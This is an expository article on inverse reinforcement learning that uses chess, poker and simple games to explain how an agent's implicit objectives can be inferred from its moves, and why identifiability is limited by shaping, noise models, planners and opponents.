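# Inferring Game-Playing Agents' Implicit Objectives with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

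## Background: objectives, rewards and choices in games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the reward, a number attached to events such as winning a game, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL starts from the behaviour, adds an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, and looks for the reward that would explain what the agent did. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including helicopter flight, where an autonomous aircraft learned the preferences of an expert pilot, and the prediction of taxi routes.

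A chess program trained to win may play as if it had some other aim, which an observer would have to infer from its moves. One reason is that training selects for behaviour that scored well, and more than one aim can produce such behaviour. If captures nearly always preceded wins in the training games, a program that pursues pieces for their own sake would have collected almost as much reward as one that pursues the king. Human players have mixed aims from the start. Someone who needs half a point to win a tournament will play for a draw, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that a poker program could benefit from learning its opponents' quirks, such as a liking for certain hands.

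The stated objective is what the agent's designers trained it to pursue or, for a human player, what the player says they are pursuing. The implicit objective is the reward that best explains what the agent does, whether or not it matches the stated objective. The term "implicit objective" describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires.

### Positions, moves and values

Most IRL work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. In chess, the state is the position, including whose turn it is and which castling rights remain, and the actions are the legal moves. A player chooses again only after the opponent replies, so the transition function depends on how the opponent plays.

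A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It describes how the agent plays, but not why. The reward function assigns a number to each event, and the agent is modeled as trying to accumulate reward. For a player who cares only about results, a win earns 1, while a loss or any move before the end earns 0. A draw earns d, the draw value, which is one half in ordinary tournament scoring.

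Value is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given point onwards:

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; in a game that always ends it can be 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first makes move a and then continues as well as possible. Under the results-only reward, without discounting, it reduces to

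Q(s, a) = probability of winning + d × probability of drawing.

In board games, a move can have high value without earning any reward. A chess player who is rewarded only for winning gets no reward for capturing the opponent's queen, but the capture usually has high value because it tends to lead to a win. Seeing a player pursue queens is therefore not yet evidence that the player finds capturing them rewarding in itself.

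The better move can depend on how much a player values a draw. In a hypothetical position, a sharp move wins 50% of the time, draws 10% and loses 40%, while a quiet move wins 20%, draws 70% and loses 10%. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw d, the sharp move is worth 0.5 + 0.1d and the quiet move 0.2 + 0.7d. These values are equal when d = 0.5, so a player should choose the quiet move if d is higher and the sharp move if it is lower.

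### From moves back to rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. For each move a that the agent played in a state s, optimality requires Q(s, a) to be at least as large as Q(s, a′) for every alternative a′. Any reward that satisfies all of these inequalities is a solution. There are always many solutions, including the useless reward of zero everywhere. Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that every policy is optimal under this reward.

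Strict optimality is too much to ask of a real player, since a single blunder may rule out the very reward that the player was pursuing. Later methods replace it with a more forgiving behavioural model, the assumed link from reward to action. The commonest is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of a move rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

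where the sum runs over all legal moves a′. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. Small errors are common under this model and large ones rare.

To estimate the reward, the analyst proposes a candidate, computes the optimal action values that follow from it, uses them to find the probability of each recorded move and multiplies these probabilities together. The candidate with the largest product is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ramachandran and Amir also weight each candidate by its prior plausibility. They state that multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, makes no moves merely to explore and follows the same policy throughout the record. A player who learns, tires or experiments breaks these assumptions. The method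 also requires a lot of computation, because the analyst must compute a new set of optimal action values for each candidate.

Suppose the player in the invented case meets ten such positions and chooses the quiet move in eight. With β = 10, the draw value that makes this record most likely is about 0.73. With β = 5 it is 0.96, and with β = 20 it is 0.62. An analyst could therefore infer either a mild or a strong fondness for draws from the same ten choices, depending on how error-prone they take the player to be. Positions where two moves have the same chance of a draw and differ only in the chance of winning can resolve this ambiguity, because the player's choices there depend on β but not on the draw value.

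The Boltzmann-rational model allows the agent to err now but computes values as though it will play perfectly afterwards. Maximum causal entropy IRL instead models an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions, both now and later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation. The bonus makes positions with several good continuations gain value relative to positions with only one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a rough model of bounded rationality, using the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train because the faster route has connections to miss. A chess player who avoids a line in which only one move keeps the position equal is behaving similarly, and an analyst using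 the Boltzmann model could mistake that caution for a preference for quiet positions.

### Rewards built from features

With a separate reward for every chess position, there would be far more unknowns than moves in any record. The usual remedy is a linear reward:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

Each feature φ measures something about the event, and each weight w sets how much it counts. For chess, φ₁ might be 1 when the player wins, φ₂ might be 1 when the game is drawn, and φ₃ might be the material that the move captures, counted in pawns. Value is then also linear. It is the weighted sum of the features' expected totals over the rest of the game, so comparing two moves means comparing their expected totals. The weights act as exchange rates between features. If a win has weight 1 and a captured pawn 0.01, the player would accept a one-percentage-point lower chance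 of winning, and an equally higher chance of losing, to capture one more pawn during the game.

When a reward is modeled as a combination of features, someone must choose the features first. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the analyst already knows the features that make up the expert's reward. Wang, Sun and Zheng, in *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), base theirs on a psychological theory of why people play, with signals for advancement, competition and relationships in the online game World of Warcraft. If no feature measures a preference, the inferred reward cannot represent it directly. For example, if attacking players also tend to give up material, and the features include material but not attack, the analyst may wrongly infer that the players dislike having material.

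How to judge a fitted reward depends on its purpose. One test counts how often the reward leads to the same moves the agent made. Arora and Doshi object that two policies may differ in only one state, and that state may decide the task. They prefer to compare how much true reward the original and reconstructed policies would earn, which is possible only when the true reward is known, as in a controlled test. An observer who wants to know what the agent is pursuing needs the correct reward, but Skalse and Abate note that a system built to imitate the agent can tolerate a wrong one as long as the imitation is good.

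### Four explanations of one bad capture

Suppose a chess program captures a pawn at the edge of the board and is checkmated on the eighth ply (a ply is one move by one player). If we fit a reward function that includes material as a feature, we might well infer that the program prefers material. The capture could have four different explanations.

- The training reward is what the learning algorithm paid out: the designers may have given the program a small bonus for every capture.
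- The pursued goal is what the trained program's choices now serve: the designers may have rewarded only wins, while training left the program with a habit of taking material even when this costs the game.
- The evaluation function is the formula or network that estimates how good a position is where search stops: the program may aim only at winning but credit an extra pawn with 100 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and deduct too little for an exposed king.
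- Search limits determine how far the program looks: it may examine six plies, so that a mate on the eighth lies beyond its view.

A capture bonus of this kind may be an example of what the essay *Reward Function Design* calls outer misalignment, in which the reward function itself reinforces behaviour contrary to the designer's intention. The program may play identically if it acquired the same goal by accident, so an observer cannot distinguish the two cases from its moves alone. The evidence is in the training code, which shows what the designers rewarded.

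The other explanations predict different play. If the search was too short, searching two plies deeper should make the program decline the pawn. If the evaluation was wrong, the extra depth would also correct the move here, because a mate found by the search overrides any estimate, but the error would persist in quieter positions where the search can't reach a forced result. A program that puts enough weight on material would take the pawn even after finding the mate. Nobody has varied the search depth in ordinary game records, so limited search can be mistaken for a preference.

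Search limits also differ greatly between programs with the same stated objective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish. The raw count is a poor measure of search quality, but a difference this large means that no single assumption about lookahead would suit both programs.

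### Where games help and where they hinder

Classical IRL requires a model of the environment. For a car joining a motorway, the analyst has to estimate that model from traffic data, and errors in it can lead the analyst to infer preferences the driver doesn't have. In chess, the rules give part of the model exactly. They also define the result, so the analyst can compare the fitted objective with a stated one. Game records are plentiful and list every move. The biggest advantage is that an experimenter can put a program back in the same position a thousand times and change only its search budget (the amount of lookahead it performs before moving), its opponent or the points awarded for a draw. Much less of this is possible with human players, because they remember earlier trials.

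However, the rules of a game do not determine how the opponent will play. A trap that loses against correct play may be the best choice against someone likely to fall into it. An analyst who computes values against a perfect opponent will then infer that the player likes risk, when the player only made a good guess about the opponent.

Long horizons cause a second difficulty. The consequences of a move may arrive dozens of plies later, and nobody can compute exact action values for the whole game. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the size of the state space as 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, or Japanese chess. At Stockfish's 70 million positions a second, visiting every chess position once would take more than 10³¹ years. Analysts therefore use an engine's estimates in place of Q, so the engine's errors affect the fitted objective. If the engine undervalues an attack that the player has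 judged correctly, the player appears to give up winning chances out of a preference for attacking.

Rewards are also rare. A player may make forty moves in a game and receive one result. Many of those moves barely alter the chance of winning, so they have nearly equal values under a results-only reward, and the choice among them reveals little about what the player values. Material can change with any capture. A feature that varies this often has many more chances to match the moves, either by coincidence or because it helps predict the result, than one that is zero until the game ends.

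## What a single player's choices can reveal about its reward

An observer with unlimited records of one chess player would know exactly how often the player chooses each legal move in every position, and how the opponent tends to reply. Several rewards would still explain the play equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one reward or only narrow the possibilities to a set of such rewards. The basic results concern one agent in a fixed environment, so the opponent's habits count as part of that environment. These results don't cover the further ambiguity that opponents cause.

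The most extreme candidate is a reward of zero everywhere. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can exclude it if the analyst assumes only that the player acts optimally. If a player doesn't care about the result, every move is optimal, including the moves a grandmaster would choose. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent players would therefore misjudge some players who want to win, so Amin and Singh require correct answers only for players who are not indifferent. The Boltzmann-rational model avoids this problem because it implies that an indifferent player chooses every legal move equally often, and few real records show that pattern.

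Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best moves unchanged. A player who earns 1 for a win and 0.01 for a captured pawn has the same preferences as one who earns 100 and 1. For a Boltzmann-rational player, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so only an analyst who knows β can recover the scale. Not knowing the scale matters little, because the ratios between rewards describe the objective. Amin and Singh also treat adding a constant to every reward as only a change of representation. That holds in their setting, where the process never ends, but chess games do end, so a player who earned an extra 0.001 for every move would have a reason to prolong the game.

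### Bonuses that the player pays back

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, can change a reward far more while leaving the play the same. It starts from any function Φ that assigns a number to each position and is zero once the game is over. The new reward for moving from position s to position s′ is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a game that runs through positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms come to

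[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

Each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and Φ(s_T) is zero because the game has ended. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, however the game went. The same holds from any later position, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift is the same for every move available in s, so the best move stays the best by the same margin. In the Boltzmann-rational formula, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the frequency of each mistake is also unchanged.

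In chess, with no discounting, let Φ be 0.01 times the material the player has captured so far, counted in pawns. Promotions aside, an observer can work this out from the missing pieces. Under the shaped reward, the player earns 0.09 for capturing a queen and 0.01 for capturing a pawn, but loses the total of these rewards when the game ends. Suppose the player has already captured 12 pawns' worth of material and must choose between an attack that wins 75% of the time and capturing a queen, which wins 70% of the time, with no draws. A player rewarded only for winning values these moves at 0.75 and 0.70, while a player with the shaped reward values them at 0.63 and 0.58, so both choose the attack.

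Now suppose the player keeps the bonus, and taking the queen leads to nine more pawns' worth of captures by the end of the game than attacking does. Leaving out what the two moves have in common, the capture is worth 0.70 + 0.09 = 0.79 and the attack 0.75, so the player takes the queen. An optimal player reveals this different objective only when the extra material lowers its chance of winning by less than the bonus adds. If taking the queen were also the best way to win, a player with the bonus and one without it would both take it. A long record of games in which capturing material is also the best way to win would provide almost no evidence about which of the two the player wants.

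A player who makes mistakes reveals somewhat more. Suppose taking the queen wins 75% of the time and the alternative wins 70%. With β = 10, a player who cares only about winning takes the queen in 62% of such positions. A player who also keeps the capture bonus takes it in 80%, because the bonus widens the gap in value from 0.05 to 0.14. But a more reliable player with β = 28 who cares only about winning would also take it in 80%. As with the draw value, we could distinguish these two players by their choices in positions where the disputed feature, material in this case, is not at stake.

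The same ambiguity can arise in a reward built from a few features. If one feature counts the material captured by each move and another counts the total captured by the end of the game, their sums over a whole game are identical. However many games are recorded, undiscounted play can then determine only the sum of the two weights. An analyst who reports a weight of 0.01 on captures and zero on the final total has chosen a split that the moves do not support.

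### What each kind of record leaves open

Whether such ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to do with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) expresses this with two functions. The first, f, takes a reward and returns the data that an agent with that reward would produce. The second, g, takes a reward and returns what the analyst wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair.

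For a Boltzmann-rational player with a known β, Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping is one of only two changes to the reward that leave the output of f the same. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible consequences of an action without changing their average. Suppose the opponent answers a certain move in one of two ways, each half the time. A player who earns 0.2 after the first reply and nothing after the second will choose the same moves as a player who earns 0.1 after either reply. S′-redistribution is not possible if the reward depends only on the position and the move.

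Optimal play leaves the reward much less constrained. The analyst can assign any value Ψ(s) to each position and build a reward around it, provided that the player's best moves achieve exactly this value and all other moves fall short by any amount. An optimal player never blunders, so its games don't show whether losing a pawn is nearly as bad as losing the game. Rewards in positions the player avoids are also almost unconstrained. For example, if a perfect player always opens by advancing the king's pawn, the positions after other first moves never appear in the record.

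| What the analyst observes, without limit | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal player | Any change to the reward that keeps the same set of best moves in every position |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational player with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy choices between stretches of play, with known β | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
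| Error-free choices between stretches of play | The scale, and in some environments any change that keeps rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

The third row describes evidence other than game records. A judge repeatedly compares two stretches of play and picks the one they prefer, making more mistakes when the two are close. Because a stretch can be as short as one move, the judge can compare a single capture with nothing, which separates the capture's immediate reward from its consequences. How often the judge makes mistakes also shows how large each difference is, so noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones.

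A Boltzmann-rational player's record is enough to predict the best play in the same environment, despite the remaining ambiguity about its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that every reward that fits such a record ranks all possible policies in the same order. An optimal player's record is enough to find the best policies, but it isn't enough to rank the others except in the most trivial environments. Neither record is guaranteed to identify the best policies in a new environment. In the example of the two replies, a new opponent who always chose the first reply would be worth 0.2 to one player and 0.1 to the other, so they might choose different moves.

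Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model, and they count what is missing. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free, one for each state. The analyst can choose any value function v and obtain a reward that fits perfectly:

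R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the player chooses a. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the strangest member of the family. The reward for each move is then just the logarithm of how often the player makes it, divided by β, and the player has no interest in the future at all. This player would produce the same games as one who plans every move in order to win.

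### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

These results assume that the player chooses moves as the model describes. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes wrong too. For a Boltzmann-rational player, an error in β alone only rescales the reward, which is harmless if the scale is free to change. If the analyst fixes a win at 1 and a loss at 0, the error makes the inferred draw value wrong instead. If the analyst only wants to find the best moves, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any player who gives every move some chance and the best moves the highest chance. The assumption of perfect optimality, by contrast, tolerates no error.

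Errors in the discount factor or the transition function are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, and prove that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition function can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more. For the discount factor, this can happen through potential shaping. Two rewards that differ by shaping produce identical play under the player's true discount factor γ₁, but if the analyst assumes γ₂, the bonuses and repayments no longer cancel, and (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is left over. This remainder is large if Φ is large enough, however close the two discount factors are. In a game, the transition function includes the opponent's replies, so a slightly inaccurate model of the opponent can also produce a large distance.

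These are worst cases over every conceivable reward, including ones with enormous bonuses that are later taken back. An analyst who considers only wins, draws and captures excludes most of these rewards, although the theorems do not quantify how much safer that is. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

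People also discount the future in ways that a single factor γ does not describe. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. In one example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting and optimal choice, with going home worth zero, would have to conclude that this person likes buying memberships.

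The paper proves that even with unlimited data and the right model of such an agent, including its discounting rule, the rewards that fit its behaviour can imply different best policies for someone who discounts in the ordinary way. In some environments, the result also holds for bounded planning, in which rewards count fully up to a fixed number of steps and then not at all. Bounded planning is a crude model of a chess player who looks a few moves ahead, since it omits the player's judgement of the position where the lookahead stops.

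When several rewards fit the evidence, most methods return one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead compute the range of answers those rewards allow and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. In their demonstration, an imaginary driver assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons in total, the fitting rewards allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, compared with up to 1.64 for an arbitrary fitting reward.

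The range is more informative than the midpoint. It includes zero, so the evidence had not established which way of driving Alice preferred. A study of a chess player could likewise report the weight on captures as the range of weights that fit the moves.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the analyst has known at least roughly how the player turns a reward into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R paired with a planner p, a function that maps rewards to policies. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the record if p(R) is the observed policy.

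Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. For example, a world champion might want to lose every game but have a planner that always produces winning moves. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the reward from the policy without knowing something about the planner.

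The obvious response is that this explanation is contrived and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy and need hardly any more code than the policy itself:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
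- a reward of 1 for each move the player actually makes and 0 for all others, with a planner that takes whatever earns most immediately;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes whatever earns least immediately.

No planner-reward pair that fits the record can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. So these three pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any other explanation can have the signs of its planner and reward reversed, which barely changes its length. If the record fits a player who wants to win and plans well, it also fits a player who wants to lose and chooses moves that work against that goal.

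The argument's last step is that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is true of humans. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify how large each bias is in each situation, and the policy alone does not contain that information. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for identifying mistakes.

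This step is less convincing for a chess program. The shortest description of a conventional engine's policy may well be its search routine together with the rules for winning. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not count against it, but would not distinguish it from the sign-reversed explanation either. The proofs also depend on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines.

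### What assumptions and new environments restore

Armstrong and Mindermann still leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation. The hope is that a few such "normative assumptions" about the planner and the reward would make it possible to infer the rest from data. Even the weak assumption that a player is better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that a champion is trying to lose.

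Learning the planner from data is harder. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and met significant practical challenges. For a conventional chess engine, it is easier to read the code, because the search routine is most or all of the planner. A player that consists of a single neural network has no separate search routine to read.

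Once the behavioural model is fixed, observing the player in more than one environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough, considering two agents that have the same reward and a known level of noise but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each environment has one unknown value per state, but requiring both policies to come from the same reward gives one equation per state-action pair. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. If they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated move frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

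Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to find an optimal player's reward, up to its scale and an added constant. Nobody studying chess has that much freedom. Amin and Singh also show that when the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible strategy. Starting chess games from unusual positions would only show more of the same policy in the same environment, because the rules and the opponent's replies would not change. This is still useful for studying a strong player who avoids many positions in ordinary games.

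Some ambiguity remains even when the opponent or the rules change. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the position and the move. If it may also depend on the next position, changing the transition probabilities cannot reveal potential shaping, because the bonuses and later deductions cancel however the opponent replies. A player whose capture bonus is later taken back would play the same way against every opponent as a player who only wants to win, so for most purposes the difference between them is unimportant.

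A change in discounting would make the two players choose differently. Suppose that after each of the player's moves there is a 2% chance that the game is abandoned, after which the player neither earns nor gives back any reward. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.98. If the game would otherwise last another 40 moves, the chance of reaching the end is about 45%. For the player with the refundable bonus, capturing a queen adds 0.09 now and takes away about 0.04 later in expectation, a net gain of 0.05. That player would capture the queen even if doing so lowered its chance of winning a completed game by up to eleven percentage points, while the player who only wants to win would accept no drop.

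This experiment works only if the player knows about the new rule and adapts to it. The theorems about several environments assume that the agent works out a new policy for each one. A trained network with fixed weights may keep behaving as it did in the old environment, and an analyst who assumes it has adapted could infer a preference that the network never had.

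## How opponents limit what play reveals

An analyst who treats the opponent as part of the environment can apply single-agent IRL to a game. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) do this for each player in turn. They hold the other players' policies fixed, average the rewards and transition probabilities over what those players do, and solve the one-player problem that remains. Rewards learned this way explain the observed play, but Fu and colleagues found that these rewards tended to produce undesirable behaviour against players who had not been in the training data.

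### Payoffs averaged over the opponent

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game where both players choose one move at the same time and then receive their payoffs. Let μ(a) be the probability that the opponent plays a, and r(a, b) the player's payoff when the opponent plays a and the player plays b. To a player who knows the opponent's habits, b is worth its average payoff,

r̄(b) = Σ μ(a) r(a, b).

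For a Boltzmann-rational player, this average replaces the action value in the choice formula. The separate payoffs affect the player's choices only through r̄(b), so the choices cannot reveal more than that average.

Imagine two players who can each choose b₁ or b₂, where b₂ always pays 1. For the first player, b₁ pays 2 if the opponent plays a₁ and 0 if the opponent plays a₂. For the second, b₁ pays 1 either way. In chess, b₁ might be a gambit (the offer of a pawn) that the first player enjoys only when the opponent accepts it. Against an opponent who plays a₁ and a₂ equally often, b₁ is worth 1 on average to both players, so they behave identically. With β = 1, other opponents separate them:

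| How often the opponent plays a₁ | First player chooses b₁ | Second player chooses b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% | 50% |
| 100% | 73% | 50% |

A million games against the evenly mixing opponent would not distinguish the two players, but a hundred games against the opponent who plays a₁ 90% of the time usually would. This ambiguity does more harm than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the best play unchanged against every opponent. Here, an analyst who picked the wrong reward would predict the wrong response as soon as the opponent changed tactics.

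### When a preference appears in the other player's moves

Perfect play can hide a preference even more thoroughly. Suppose White chooses between openings A and B, and Black has time to prepare for only one. If White plays the opening Black did not prepare for, White gains 1 and Black loses 1. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, White plays A half the time and Black prepares for A half the time.

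Now suppose White comes to value surprising Black with A more highly, at 3. In the new equilibrium, White still plays A half the time, but Black prepares for it three-quarters of the time.

The reason is that a player randomises only when both moves are equally good. Let q be the probability that Black prepares for A, and let u₁₁ and u₁₂ be White's payoffs for playing A when Black has prepared for A and for B. The payoffs for playing B are u₂₁ and u₂₂. White is indifferent when

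q u₁₁ + (1 − q) u₁₂ = q u₂₁ + (1 − q) u₂₂,

which gives

q = (u₂₂ − u₁₂) / (u₁₁ − u₁₂ − u₂₁ + u₂₂).

The right-hand side contains only White's payoffs, although q describes Black's play. By the same argument, Black's payoffs determine White's mix, so an analyst could not detect White's fondness from White's own moves.

Mistakes restore some of the evidence. If both players are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, White plays A about 66% of the time. With β = 10, this falls to 55%, so White's moves are weaker evidence of its preferences when the players are more reliable. Perfect players never need to randomise within a chess game, because both see the whole board, but in poker a predictable player is easy to exploit, so the problem is hard to avoid.

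### Many games behind one equilibrium

In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) study the feasible reward set, which contains every combination of rewards that would make the observed play an equilibrium. Their running example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria.

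An observer who only sees both players hunt stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the partner hunts hare could be anything. In one feasible game, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In another, each player loses 10 when both hunt hare, which creates new equilibria where exactly one of them hunts stag. Freihaut and Ramponi note that a single equilibrium can fit reward structures that change the nature of the game.

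Noisy play narrows the set of possible games. With β = 0.5 for one hunter and β = 1 for the other, the original payoffs lead them to choose stag about 78% and 89% of the time. If the analyst knows both values of β and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, these frequencies give two equations. Solving them shows that stag is worth about 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag, and hare about 1 more than stag when the partner hunts hare. This rules out both of the strange games, although the level of the payoffs remains unknown.

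This inference relies heavily on the assumption that the hunters have equal payoffs. Each hunter faces a partner with different habits, so under that assumption their combined choices are in effect those of one player against two opponents. Without it, each hunter's record would give one equation for two unknown payoff differences.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in longer games with noisy players, single-agent methods recover at most the average reward for each of a player's moves, weighted by how often the opponent makes each reply. They identify one exception, zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) whose reward is the sum of a term for each player's own move. In these games, an analyst can recover a player's term up to an added constant, because the opponent's choice changes the reward of all the player's options by the same amount. A bonus for one's own captures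 has this form, but the chance of winning does not, because the value of a move depends on the reply.

### What both players' moves reveal in a zero-sum game

Being zero-sum helps in another way: both players' choices carry information about the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use this in games where both players are Boltzmann-rational and each responds to the other's actual mix, a situation called a quantal response equilibrium. Let Q(a, b) be what the first player gains and the second loses, and let μ and ν be their policies. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives, for each of the first player's moves a,

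Σ ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(a₁, b)] = (1/β) log [μ(a) / μ(a₁)],

where a₁ is any fixed reference move. The second player's moves give similar equations with the sign reversed. If the players have m and n moves, there are m + n − 2 equations in all. With ten moves each, that is 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs.

Liao and colleagues therefore build the payoffs from d features with unknown weights. The weights have a unique solution exactly when d of the equations are independent (rank d). This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but meeting that limit does not guarantee a unique solution. In one of their simulations, each player had six moves and there were six weights, which gave ten equations for six unknowns. Fewer than six of the equations were independent, and the inferred payoffs did not converge to the true ones as the sample grew to a million pairs of moves. The policies implied by those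 payoffs did converge to the true policies.

When the rank condition fails, the algorithm constructs a set of bounded weights that fit the data. The distance between this set and the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves this distance.

Another test used a game with four states, six steps and five moves for each player. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the mean error in the rewards fell from 2.46 to 1.44, while the error in the predicted policies fell from 0.0071 to 0.0024. Under the N^(−1/2) rule, ten times as much data should divide an error by about 3.2. The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7. A fitted reward that predicts moves almost perfectly may therefore still be a poor account of what the players want.

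All of this assumes that β is known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops that assumption and instead fixes the overall size of the reward weights, since the size and β cannot both be recovered from play. If the analyst assumes the wrong size, the ratios between the weights still come out correctly. In a simulated game with 20 moves for each player and eight features, the error in the ratios stayed low when the assumed size ranged from a tenth to ten times the true one. The method does assume that both players have the same β, which would poorly describe a strong engine playing a weak one.

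### One opponent can be insufficient with any amount of data

An analyst may not need to recover the exact reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, ask whether the data are good enough to choose a policy against the player, a property they call strategic identifiability. In their setting, a leader commits to a policy, and a Boltzmann-rational follower observes it and responds. The analyst infers the follower's reward and computes the leader policy that would be best if the inference were right. The loss is how much less this policy earns against the real follower than the best possible policy would.

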